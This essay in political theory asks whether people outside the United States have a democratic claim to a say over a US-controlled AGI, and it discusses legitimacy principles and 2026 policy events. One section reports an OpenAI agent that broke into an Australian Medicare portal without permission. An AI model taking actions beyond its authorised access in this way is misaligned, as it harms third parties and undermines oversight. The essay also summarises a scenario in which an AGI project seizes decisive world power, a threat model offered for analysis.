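# Democratic legitimacy claims of non-Americans over a US-controlled AGI

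## Who controls advanced AI and what legitimacy means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Many of the companies trying to build it are American, and the US government has more power over them than any other government does. If one of them succeeds, or if the US government takes over the work, a small number of Americans will make decisions that everyone else has to live with. About 96 per cent of humanity lives outside the United States and cannot vote its leaders out. Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether people affected by another country's decisions but unable to vote there have a democratic claim to take part in those decisions, mostly in relation to issues such as carbon emissions, border control and war. AGI is a new and possibly extreme case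 of the same dispute.

Here, an AGI is US-controlled if the US government, American companies under US law, or the two together have the final say over its training, release and use. Outsiders are people who cannot vote in US elections because they are not US citizens, wherever they live. A Kenyan engineer on a work visa in Seattle is an outsider, and so is her family in Nairobi. The demos is the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision.

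On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability, which would be stronger than AGI and come later. The argument about world government below depends on this distinction between AGI and superintelligence.

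### Three forms of American control

Private companies currently control advanced AI. Their boards and chief executives decide what to train and when to release it, within the limits of US law. A US government project would put elected officials and their appointees in charge, whether the government built the system itself or took over a company's work. A US-led coalition, which so far exists only in proposals, would give selected partner governments formal governing rights over the project.

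The White House can apparently sway decisions that a private company's directors regard as their own. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid a scandal, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him. No statute gives a president a vote on who runs Nvidia, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors to reinstate Huang.

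### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the note.

1. Suppose that alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can make an AI system reliably follow the aims they give it. The first project to build AGI then has to choose those aims, and to write them down in a constitution or model specification.
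2. No such document covers every case, and someone must be able to amend it. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word on both. The board then controls how its AGI systems behave, and also how the later systems behave that those systems help to build.
3. AGI can itself do AI research. If this speeds up progress enough (an "intelligence explosion"), AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, while the rest of the world has nothing comparable.
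4. Unless other actors intervene fast, the project gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no other state could resist its will. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or stop rivals from developing superintelligence.
5. At that moment the project determines what happens next for the world. It could give power back, for instance by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders, but it would do so by its own choice.

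The last step matters most for democratic theory because a ruler who may return power at his discretion still holds it, and everyone else depends on his goodwill even if he never harms them. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this condition domination.

MacAskill and Hadshar say the likelihood of this outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long fast progress can continue (and so how capable the resulting system becomes), and how much the project can do without third parties. They think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely. About the extreme case, in which progress is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated, they claim only that present evidence cannot rule it out. Their argument depends on several uncertain things all being true. They also describe the note as closer to work in progress than a finished publication, and its list of what a superintelligent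 project could do as speculative.

Concentration looks like the most doubtful condition. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that other states could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking parts until they got access to the model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes the models that the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release openly as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Still, a lead of a few months could matter far more in a fast race than in a slow one, so the size of today's lead does not settle whether control will be concentrated.

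If the conditions fail, the consequences depend on which one fails. If progress meets bottlenecks and competitors catch up, American control of AGI resembles other kinds of concentrated economic power: outsiders can change supplier, and their governments can bargain or regulate what companies sell on their territory. Outsiders would still have a complaint, though a narrower one, because even far weaker systems already affect people across borders. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* recalls that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, among other sites. Australians had no vote on the rules under which the company was running those agents. If alignment fails, no group of people controls AGI, and the only decision left in which anyone could claim a share is the decision to build it.

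Whether a company or a government controls the AGI also matters. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government can watch it, has much more force, and can seize it. A government project has no such overseer. Their first choice is a coalition of democracies, but they still prefer government control to private control, because governments have far more legitimacy to exercise political power than corporate boards, which were not designed to hold it. But the US government's legitimacy comes from American voters. If control moved from a company to the US government, someone in Lagos would still have no vote, and there would be one fewer check on whoever controlled the AGI.

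### Where the decisions lie in December 2026

Five decisions about AGI matter most to outsiders: whether to build it, which values and rules it follows, who gets access to it, how those who control it use it against others, and how they share its gains.

Companies decide whether to build advanced AI, and the president has said he will not stand in their way. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report on the White House meeting of 29 September 2026, where the two sides set out their relationship in a written accord. Earlier that day, according to the Associated Press's first version of the story, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development. Companies can still choose restraint, as OpenAI did the day before when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

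Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the document from that meeting, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and Business Standard points out that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies are to meet and work out standards among themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which refers to a positive future for "the American people and the world", although the rest of the world has no seat on any of the oversight committees.

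The signatories have since agreed to dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date. The companies have committed to setting up these procedures, but they can still decide how strict the procedures will be.

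Under a separate voluntary framework, which the administration agreed with leading companies in August 2026, developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models it covers, and the list of "trusted partners" who get the most powerful models early is also secret. In October Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Much of this is closed to American citizens and foreigners alike.

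American citizens, however, can respond by voting. In the midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. It is unclear whether laws will follow. Non-Americans had no comparable vote, though US decisions that month affected them too. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted American chips in data centres abroad, and a week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist.

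One foreign government, China's, does have a channel to Washington. At the end of September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives Bessent's account of the agenda: sharing practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should have no autonomy in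 major military actions. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even on Bessent's version, the agreement calls for human involvement in military uses of AI but does not limit how either country may use AI against others.

China obtained this hearing because it is a rival with advanced AI of its own. That reason does not apply to Brazil or Indonesia, and the leaders who speak for China's 1.4 billion people did not win a competitive election. The American position toward other countries is plainer. Veja reports that in Shenzhen Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and will not allow it.

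| Decision | Who takes it today |
|---|---|
| Whether to build AGI | The companies; the president has promised not to limit them |
| Which values and rules it follows | Each company, with controls that it designs and an auditor that it hires |
| Who gets access | The companies for models, with some early access under an unpublished framework; the Commerce Department for exports of advanced chips |
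| How its holders use it against others | The president, through the armed forces and intelligence agencies; some talks with China |
| How they share its gains | The companies and their owners; Congress, through taxation |

Outsiders have a formal role only in the fourth row, and that role is limited to consultation. The last row is the emptiest because none of the accord's four steps covers how wealth from AI is distributed, inside or outside the United States.

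### What kind of claim is a claim to legitimacy?

"Legitimacy" has two senses that people often confuse. Those in power have normative legitimacy if they have the right to hold that power. They have sociological legitimacy, a sense that goes back to Max Weber, if the people under them believe they have the right to rule. A government can have one without the other, since people may accept a regime out of habit or because of propaganda, and may hate a government that has the right to rule. If a survey found that most Indians or Germans trusted American companies with AGI, that would be evidence of sociological legitimacy, but it would not show whether the companies had the right to control AGI. Sociological legitimacy still matters, because people who reject a power's right to rule are more likely to resist it.

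People disagree about the normative question of what confers the right. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of those governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results for them. He linked these to Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". The September accord offers the world some output legitimacy, through a promise of safety, but no input legitimacy. A democratic claim to a say is mainly about input, so it won't persuade someone who thinks good results are enough unless they see a reason why outsiders' own participation should count.

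Legitimacy also differs from justice in the sharing of gains. If an American AGI project paid every person on earth an equal share of its profits, many people would call that just. But the project could stop the payments the next year, and the recipients would have had no part in setting them. Conversely, a world assembly with full authority over AGI could vote for a grossly unfair division. Outsiders might have a claim to a share of the gains or to a vote without having both, so each claim needs its own argument.

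An AGI project also has prudential reasons to treat other countries well, and these are easy to mistake for respect. Forethought recommends that countries outside the project receive major benefits and credible reassurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty, because countries afraid of a world government might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. This is sensible advice to the project, but the reason for following it would disappear once outsiders had become too weak to do any harm, which is when their complaint about legitimacy would be most serious.

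### The boundary problem

A vote alone cannot settle whether non-Americans should have a say over a US-controlled AGI, because someone must first decide who votes. Suppose every American opposes giving outsiders a say and every outsider supports it. The proposal fails unanimously if only Americans vote, but passes by 96 percent to 4 if everyone on earth does. Both counts are correct, and the results differ only because the electorates differ. An earlier vote could choose the electorate, but that vote would need an electorate too, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name Frederick Whelan gave it in the 1980s.

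People on both sides take for granted who should get to decide. An American who says that the people have already spoken, in November 2026 for example, assumes that Americans are the right people to ask. An advocate of a global vote who points out that most of humanity would want one assumes the same about humanity. The existing boundary has no democratic origin either. The United States got its borders through war, purchase, treaty and settlement, mostly without asking the people who lived on either side of them.

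Democracies can enlarge their electorates by voting. In 1920, legislatures that men had mostly elected ratified the Nineteenth Amendment, which barred American states from denying women the vote. The infinite regress of needing a vote to decide who may vote is therefore less of a practical difficulty than it seems, because an existing electorate can always act. The philosophical difficulty remains. Few people now believe that women's claim to the vote began with ratification, or that it would have been a bad claim had the amendment failed. Ratification recognised a claim that rested on something else, so anyone who says that an electorate has drawn its boundary wrongly needs a principle that does not itself come from a vote.

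A principle for defining the demos need not pick out the same people for every decision. The decision to build AGI may expose every living person to some risk, whereas a rule about access may affect a particular country or one company's customers, so different people could have a claim over each. Whether they do depends on what gives a person a claim. The most familiar and most expansive answer is that people have a claim over a decision if it affects them.

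## The all-affected principle

The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern wording in 1970, when he wrote that people should have a "right to participate" in any government whose decisions affect them. The sixth-century Code of Justinian contains a much older version of the idea, a maxim of Roman private law that all must approve what touches all alike.

According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he saw that it could have far-reaching consequences. A city's schools may matter to one resident and its zoning to another, so the electorate might have to change with every issue. A friend in Latin America had also told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because American politics mattered so much to his country. Dahl thought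 the remark might have some wisdom in it. The case for giving non-Americans a say over a US-controlled AGI starts from the same idea and faces the same doubts.

### Actually, probably or possibly affected

The principle could cover the people a decision actually affects, those it will probably affect, or those it could possibly affect. Suppose an American company is deciding whether to offer hospitals in Nigeria an AI system that diagnoses illness. On the "actual" reading, if the company says yes, Nigerian patients get better care, so the decision affects them and they should have had a say. If it says no, their lives go on as before and they never had a claim. Nobody could draw up the list of voters until the vote was over. Worse, the patients would have no standing to contest a refusal, the outcome they have most reason to contest.

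People can estimate probabilities in advance, which makes the "probable" reading look better, but the chance of a yes depends on who is deciding. If the directors never consider unprofitable markets, a yes is very unlikely, and Nigerians lose their claim to a say because the directors already ignore them.

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin avoids this circle by assuming nothing about the outcome. A decision-making body could in principle choose almost anything, so he includes everyone whose interests any possible outcome might affect. He accepts that nearly everyone on earth should therefore have a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything, though he calls this wildly impractical.

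*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critical paper, agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and concludes that the principle therefore cannot serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between democratic units. If the answer is always "everyone", it doesn't distinguish one electorate from another. This is a serious problem for a theory of school boards, but it matters less for the decision to build AGI, because "everyone" is a plausible answer there on any of the three readings. Goodin's reading is harder to accept for small decisions, since it also gives a farmer in Peru a vote on the layout of a chatbot's menu.

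### The argument for outsiders

The argument has four premises and a fairly modest conclusion.

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it.
2. This holds for decisions by companies as well as by governments.
3. A given decision about US-controlled AGI affects outsiders' interests.
4. Outsiders have no adequate influence over that decision now.
5. Outsiders should therefore have some influence over it.

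Dahl's wording covers only governments, so the second premise is an addition. Fung and Gray use a Neal Stephenson novel to illustrate why many theorists want it. In the novel, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The state government is too libertarian to object, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Some countries benefit from the change in climate and others get worse storms, but none of them has a democratic way to influence the billionaire. Without the second premise, the argument would not cover most current decisions about advanced AI, because companies make them.

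Erman and Furendal (2025) similarly argue in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that because AI affects everyone, its development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control. For them, what should be governed democratically, who should have a say, and how all depend on why we value democracy and what reasons there are to extend it to AI. This matters for the first premise. If democracy is valuable because it protects people's interests, a serious threat to an outsider's interests looks like a good reason to include her. But an effect on her may not be enough if democracy is valuable because it lets members of one society rule together as equals.

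In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) object to judging AI governance only by its results. They hold that legitimate global governance requires at least a democratic minimum, and find that much of what exists falls short. They also distinguish governance *of* AI from governance *by* AI, and argue that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI systems would reduce legitimacy. Such delegation is a further difficulty for outsiders, because a seat on the board that oversees an AGI would be worth less if the board had already delegated the important decisions to the system.

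Of the five decisions, the third premise is easiest to establish for the use of AGI against others. A country whose army an AGI could disarm has about as much at stake as a country can have. But the principle would also give the citizens of an aggressor state a say over whether its victims may use AGI to defend themselves, since the defence would affect them badly. Joseph Carens offers a solution in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024) by separating who should decide from which options are morally permissible, since some options are impermissible whoever votes for them. An unprovoked attack is one of these, so the victims' main complaint is that the attack was wrong, and their lack of a vote is secondary. The claim to a say matters more where several options are permissible and the burden falls abroad, for instance in deciding how much risk of accidental war to accept when placing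 autonomous weapons near another country's border.

The decision to build AGI is nearly as strong a case. If AGI carries a real risk of catastrophe, everyone shares the risk and nobody can move away from it. Non-Americans also have a stake in the benefits. Someone with an incurable disease may want AGI as soon as possible, so the principle supports giving people a say without implying that they would vote to stop the project. Much of this argument depends on the risk being more than negligible. If AGI arrives slowly and safely, the claim rests on its economic effects alone.

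Some decisions about an AGI affect people much more than others. Whether it will help a government identify protesters matters a great deal to people in any country where it operates. Its default tone, subscription tiers and app design matter very little, and a dissatisfied customer can switch to another product. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept exit as an alternative to a voice in such cases, giving consumer choice in a well-functioning market as an example. But exit is only valuable while there are rivals to switch to, and a project with a decisive advantage would have none.

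When a decision is about access, the strength of the claim depends on what people lose by going without. Waiting a few weeks for a slightly better model is a small loss, while permanent exclusion from a technology that every competitive business or army needs is a large one. Only Goodin's reading counts this larger loss, because it includes people whom a different decision would have helped.

People who live by selling their labour have more at stake in how the gains from AGI are shared. A garment worker in Dhaka may lose her wage to AGI, and decisions in Washington or San Francisco about sharing the profits may determine whether anything replaces it. A sceptic will answer that American tax policy already affects the world's poor, and few people think this entitles them to a vote on it. A follower of Goodin can accept that they are entitled to one. A more cautious defender can say that the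 worker's claim is stronger because the project that holds the gains would also have taken away her livelihood.

### Nozick's suitors

In Robert Nozick's 1974 counterexample, four men want to marry the same woman. Her decision greatly affects each of them, but none of them has a right to take part in it. If so, the first premise is false as it stands, because a decision can affect people greatly without giving them a claim to influence it.

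Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, replies that the only interests that count are those in self-determination and self-development, meaning people's ability to govern and develop their own lives. Giving the suitors a vote would let their preferences override the woman's self-determination, so the value that justifies the principle also rules out applying it here.

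Carens agrees that the suitors have no claim, but he points out how much the example takes for granted. In the early 1970s the law did not allow the woman to marry another woman, and staying single brought serious legal and social restrictions. Other people had already decided which options she had, and Nozick's question about who decides leaves that out.

The example gives little support to a company's claim to sole authority over AGI. The woman is deciding about her own life and leaves her suitors free to live theirs, whereas a company that decides whether to risk global catastrophe is deciding about everyone's life. The company has a much better claim to sole authority over matters such as its office hours or brand name. Americans as a people might argue that governing themselves is more like the woman's choice than anything a company does. That seems right for much domestic policy, but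 it is harder to argue for a decision that exposes other countries to conquest.

### Important interests and weaker forms of influence

Nozick's example shows that the principle can include people who have no claim. The indeterminacy objection is that nobody can tell whom the principle includes, because applying it requires knowing a decision's effects, and people cannot list the effects of a technology that does not exist yet. Goodin removes the uncertainty by including everyone, but his critics complain that this turns the principle into ordinary cosmopolitanism, the view that political claims belong to all individuals equally, so that the word "affected" adds almost nothing.

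Warren's narrower test helps here too, because it covers only decisions that threaten people's ability to govern and develop their own lives. That includes the power to disarm a country but not the chatbot's menu. People still have to agree on which interests are essential, so part of the boundary problem remains. They should disagree less, though, since hardly anyone thinks that survival or a livelihood is inessential.

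A defender can also ask for less than a vote. Fung and Gray count protest, representation by a trade union, and standing to speak before a public body as forms of influence. The weakest form on their list is a duty on decision makers to review how their choices affect others. They also describe a more modest use of the principle as a tripwire, where harm to people who have no say in a decision is a reason to investigate. The investigation may show that the real problem is something else, such as a violation of rights. By this standard, several of the five decisions already call for investigation. The weaker forms are easier to grant but also easier to ignore, since a company could publish a careful review of how its model will affect Indonesia and then proceed as planned.

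The political theorist Terry Macdonald, a contributor to Fung and Gray's edited volume, offers a reading that is realist because it starts from the institutions that actually exercise power, rather than from an ideal global electorate. It is also pluralist, because those institutions include companies, charities, markets and informal networks as well as states, and each may call for different participants and a different form of participation. Macdonald counts more than votes and speeches as political agency, since people also shape institutions by complying with them or stalling, and by giving or withholding money and attention.

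On this reading, the relevant bodies for AGI are those that already exist or soon will, such as the board committees under the September accord, the companies' joint work on standards, and the offices that license chip exports. An outsider could ask for a place in one of these without waiting for a world parliament. Macdonald recognises the objection that starting from existing institutions may entrench the injustices that shaped them. A further problem is that people can gain influence by refusing to cooperate only while someone needs their cooperation, and an AGI that replaced foreign workers, customers and suppliers would end that need.

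### Influence in proportion to stakes

Even if outsiders should have some influence, it need not equal that of Americans. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes, where a person's stake is how much the choice between the available options affects their interests. They define interests broadly, to include flourishing and not just money or strength of feeling. Everyone with a stake should therefore have some power, and no one else should. On this view, equal votes in a national election are a special case, justified because citizens' stakes in national politics are roughly equal.

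They give three reasons for the rule. Equal votes are disrespectful when people with little at stake can outvote people with a great deal. Proportional votes also give people more control over the matters that concern them most. The third reason is a theorem. Suppose the options are *x* and *y*. Write *I*(*x*) for how well a person's interests fare under *x*, and let *f* be a function that gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Give each person's vote the weight

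|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|,

which is the size of the difference that the choice makes to her. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, *x* wins exactly when the weighted gains of its supporters exceed the weighted losses of its opponents. So the vote always selects the option with the higher total of *f*-adjusted interests. Simple majority rule offers no such guarantee, since 60 people with almost nothing at stake can impose a ruinous loss on 40.

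Americans are about 4.2 per cent of humanity. If an American's average stake in some decision is *k* times an outsider's, the American share of the total weight is

0.042*k* / (0.042*k* + 0.958).

If everyone has an equal stake, Americans' share of the weight is 4.2 per cent. It rises to about 18 per cent if each American has five times as much at stake as an outsider, and to about 30 per cent at ten times. For Americans to hold half the weight, each would need about 23 times an outsider's stake (0.958 ÷ 0.042 ≈ 22.8). The present arrangement, in which outsiders have no vote, would be justified only if they had no stake.

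The ratio varies greatly between decisions. A decision about where to put a data centre in Ohio affects Ohioans far more than 23 times as much as it affects the average foreigner. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, a person in Lagos would lose about as much as a person in Ohio. For decisions about sharing gains, the ratio could even fall below one. If income is a crude stand-in for interests and *f* is a logarithm, an extra $1,000 a year is worth about 33 times as much to someone who has $2,000 as to someone who has $80,000.

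Brighouse and Fleurbaey think their principle "cries out" for some kind of world government because so many issues now have worldwide consequences. They also reject giving people extra votes for technical expertise. Experts may persuade others during the debate, but knowing more does not entitle them to represent other people's interests. On this view, an AI company would not be entitled to extra weight for understanding the technology best.

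Applying this rule requires someone to measure the stakes, which is difficult. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that people often know roughly how large the stakes are without knowing which option each person prefers, so a vote is still needed. That may be true of decisions about a school or a river, but much of the disagreement about AGI is over how large the stakes are. Someone who expects catastrophe will see nearly equal stakes worldwide, while someone who expects an ordinary industry will see larger stakes for the country that hosts it. Whoever sets the weights would have to take a side, so it seems wiser to use the rule as a rough guide than as a formula for an election.

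Some egalitarians reject unequal votes altogether. Niko Kolodny argues that if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal one, because a person whose vote counts twice seems to stand above a person whose vote counts once. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues in response that weighting votes by people's stakes need not undermine equal relations. This dispute matters for how much say outsiders should get, but it gives less reason to think they should get none.

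### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal is a useful hard case because the intrusion was real but caused rather little harm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending at OpenAI's request. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but the company found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

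OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, it emailed a public address for cybersecurity tip-offs. Staff noticed the email the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and compared the agent to someone who had climbed a fairly low fence without being asked to (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

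A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) adds that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, which take actions their users did not intend.

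The claim to redress is the easiest to defend, and it hardly needs the all-affected principle. The agent entered a system without permission, which would have been wrong even if Australians had held seats on OpenAI's board. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. People cannot seek redress for something they don't know about, so a claim to redress implies a claim to prompt notice. No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026), whereas the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. Australia is also considering mandatory reporting, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support it. After changing its procedures, the company alerted the state of New South Wales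 to another hack within 48 hours, KBC reports in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

Consultation needs a different argument, because nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Medicare. The company decided to run capable agents with internet access and without the usual safeguards, and that policy exposed many organisations to some risk. Before June, hardly anyone would have said that it would probably affect an Australian statistics portal. Only a reading of the principle that counts possible effects would have included Australians in advance, so the incident is some evidence for Goodin's side of that dispute. It supports asking foreign governments about testing rules before agents run, and giving them reasons when a company rejects their advice.

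Giving Australians a vote seems too much. The effect on individual Australians was slight, well short of the essential interests Warren has in mind, and their parliament can regulate what companies do to systems in Australia. It could also draw public attention that poorer countries with smaller markets might not get, so those countries may have less to rely on.

The case for offering only redress and consultation also depends on the harm being small and repairable. Australia could close the portal, move the data and demand an apology. If the holders of an AGI disarmed a country or lost control of the system, a hearing four months later could not repair the harm. Influence over such decisions is useful only before they are made, so the claim to a binding say is stronger.

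## The all-subjected principle

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who is subject to a power's laws or coercion. It covers fewer relationships than the all-affected principle. A shopkeeper in Recife has a claim to a say over what Brazil's government does, because it taxes her, licenses her shop and can put her in prison. A rise in American interest rates can ruin her, but that harm alone gives her no claim to a say over the American central bankers, who don't give her orders.

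"Subject" can mean several things, however. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, points out that the many formulations in the literature often amount to different versions of the principle. A legal version covers the people on whom a legal system imposes duties. A coercive version covers the people against whom a power uses or threatens force. A factual version covers the people whom an institution rules in practice, whatever the law says, because it sets the terms on which they live. The philosopher Nancy Fraser holds something like the factual version. Her criterion, as quoted in *Deterritorializing Democratic Legitimacy* (2024), is joint subjection to "a structure of governance that sets the ground rules" for people's dealings with each other.

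The shopkeeper is subject to Brazil in all of these senses, as most people are to their own state. The versions differ mainly in which outsiders count as subjected.

Theorists also disagree about what subjection entitles people to. On a narrow reading, which *Deterritorializing Democratic Legitimacy* links to the republican idea of freedom, people are entitled to contest the coercion they are under, so that nobody has arbitrary power over them. On a wide reading, which goes back to Rousseau and Kant, they are entitled to be equal co-authors of the law, because people who obey a law they helped make still govern themselves. An outsider could have the narrow claim without the wide one.

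### Why many theorists prefer subjection

The principle's main attraction is that it seems easier to apply than the all-affected principle. Nobody can list everyone a decision will affect, but it is roughly clear who has to obey a state's laws. The principle also handles Nozick's example of the suitors without a theory of which interests are important, since the woman's refusal disappoints the men but does not put them under her authority. Many theorists also think it captures what is distinctive about democracy, that people govern themselves.

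Because the principle is this precise, it does not clearly cover some of the ways AGI could harm outsiders. Building AGI might expose a woman in Lagos to catastrophe without requiring her to do anything. A garment worker in Dhaka who loses her wage to AGI has not obeyed anyone. Of the five decisions, only the use of AGI against others plainly involves subjection. Extending the principle to the other four requires a further argument.

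### Do borders coerce foreigners?

Immigration law is where political theorists have argued most about whether a state can subject people who live outside it. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, gives a short argument that it can:

1. A state owes a democratic justification for its coercive power to everyone over whom it exercises that power.
2. By controlling its borders, a state exercises coercive power over foreigners as well as citizens.
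3. It therefore owes foreigners, as well as citizens, a democratic justification for its border controls.

A democratic justification requires that the people concerned be able to take part in the political process on terms consistent with their freedom and equality. An enlightened autocrat would not meet this requirement, even if everyone could reasonably accept his laws. The all-affected principle would make Abizadeh's case easier, and he does not reject it, but he argues from the more restricted all-subjected principle to show that even this leads to a radical conclusion.

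Critics usually object to the word "everyone" in the first premise, because they think a state owes democratic justification only to its own people. Abizadeh replies that this assumes an answer to the boundary problem. He adds that drawing a border itself exercises power over the people it shuts out, whose views the state may then ignore. He concludes that the demos is in principle unbounded. This could be put into practice without a world referendum on visas. Citizens could have the greatest say, foreigners who badly need to enter a smaller one, and foreigners with little interest in entering the smallest. A global institution could also delegate control back to individual states, provided foreigners took part in the delegation.

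The second premise depends on what coercion is. Following Joseph Raz, Abizadeh thinks an autonomous life requires certain mental capacities, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from other people's wills. Threatening someone with force always invades her independence, even if she has plenty of other options. On his account, a threat by P subjects Q to coercion when all of these conditions hold:

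1. P tells Q that outcome X will follow if Q does A.
2. Q believes that doing A and suffering X is worse for her than neither.
3. P makes the threat because P thinks X gives Q a reason not to do A.
4. Q believes that P is able and willing to carry it out.
5. X involves physical force against Q.

A person can be subject to a coercive threat without wanting to do what it forbids. The law against murder threatens people who would never kill anyone, and US border law threatens a Zambian with no travel plans as well as one waiting at the border. If someone holds back partly to avoid the threatened consequence, the threat has also *actually* coerced her, but subjection alone is enough to trigger the demand for justification.

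### Miller's reply and Abizadeh's answer

The political philosopher David Miller, in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), distinguishes coercion, which forces someone into a fairly specific course of action, from prevention, which stops her from doing one thing but leaves her free to do everything else. He concludes that border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom but do not give them democratic entitlements. He makes an exception for prevention that leaves people without an adequate range of options.

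Miller's examples make the distinction look natural. In one, Jane tells Peter that she will come to dinner anywhere except a particular Thai restaurant. This removes one of Peter's options but hardly reduces his autonomy. In another, a landowner threatens to have anyone who lands on his remote Scottish island shot, but most people never learn of the threat. In a third, a householder keeps out a neighbour who insists on coming in, and doesn't owe him a democratic procedure before doing so.

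Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers that Jane's threat involves no force. If she threatened to kill or imprison Peter for going to the Thai restaurant, he would be subject to coercion even if he had a hundred other restaurants to choose from. Abizadeh adds that people's lack of interest in the island does not make them independent, just as a servant content with a generous master is not independent if he would beat her for trying to leave. As for the neighbour, the householder can rely on a law that authorises him to keep trespassers out. Only that law, not each use of it, needs a democratic origin.

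Abizadeh's most damaging point is that most criminal law is only preventive. If preventive laws needed no democratic justification, a state could deny its own citizens a say over the laws on murder, theft and trespass. Miller himself had argued in 1989, against Friedrich Hayek, that a person who obeys a law to avoid the penalty has still been coerced.
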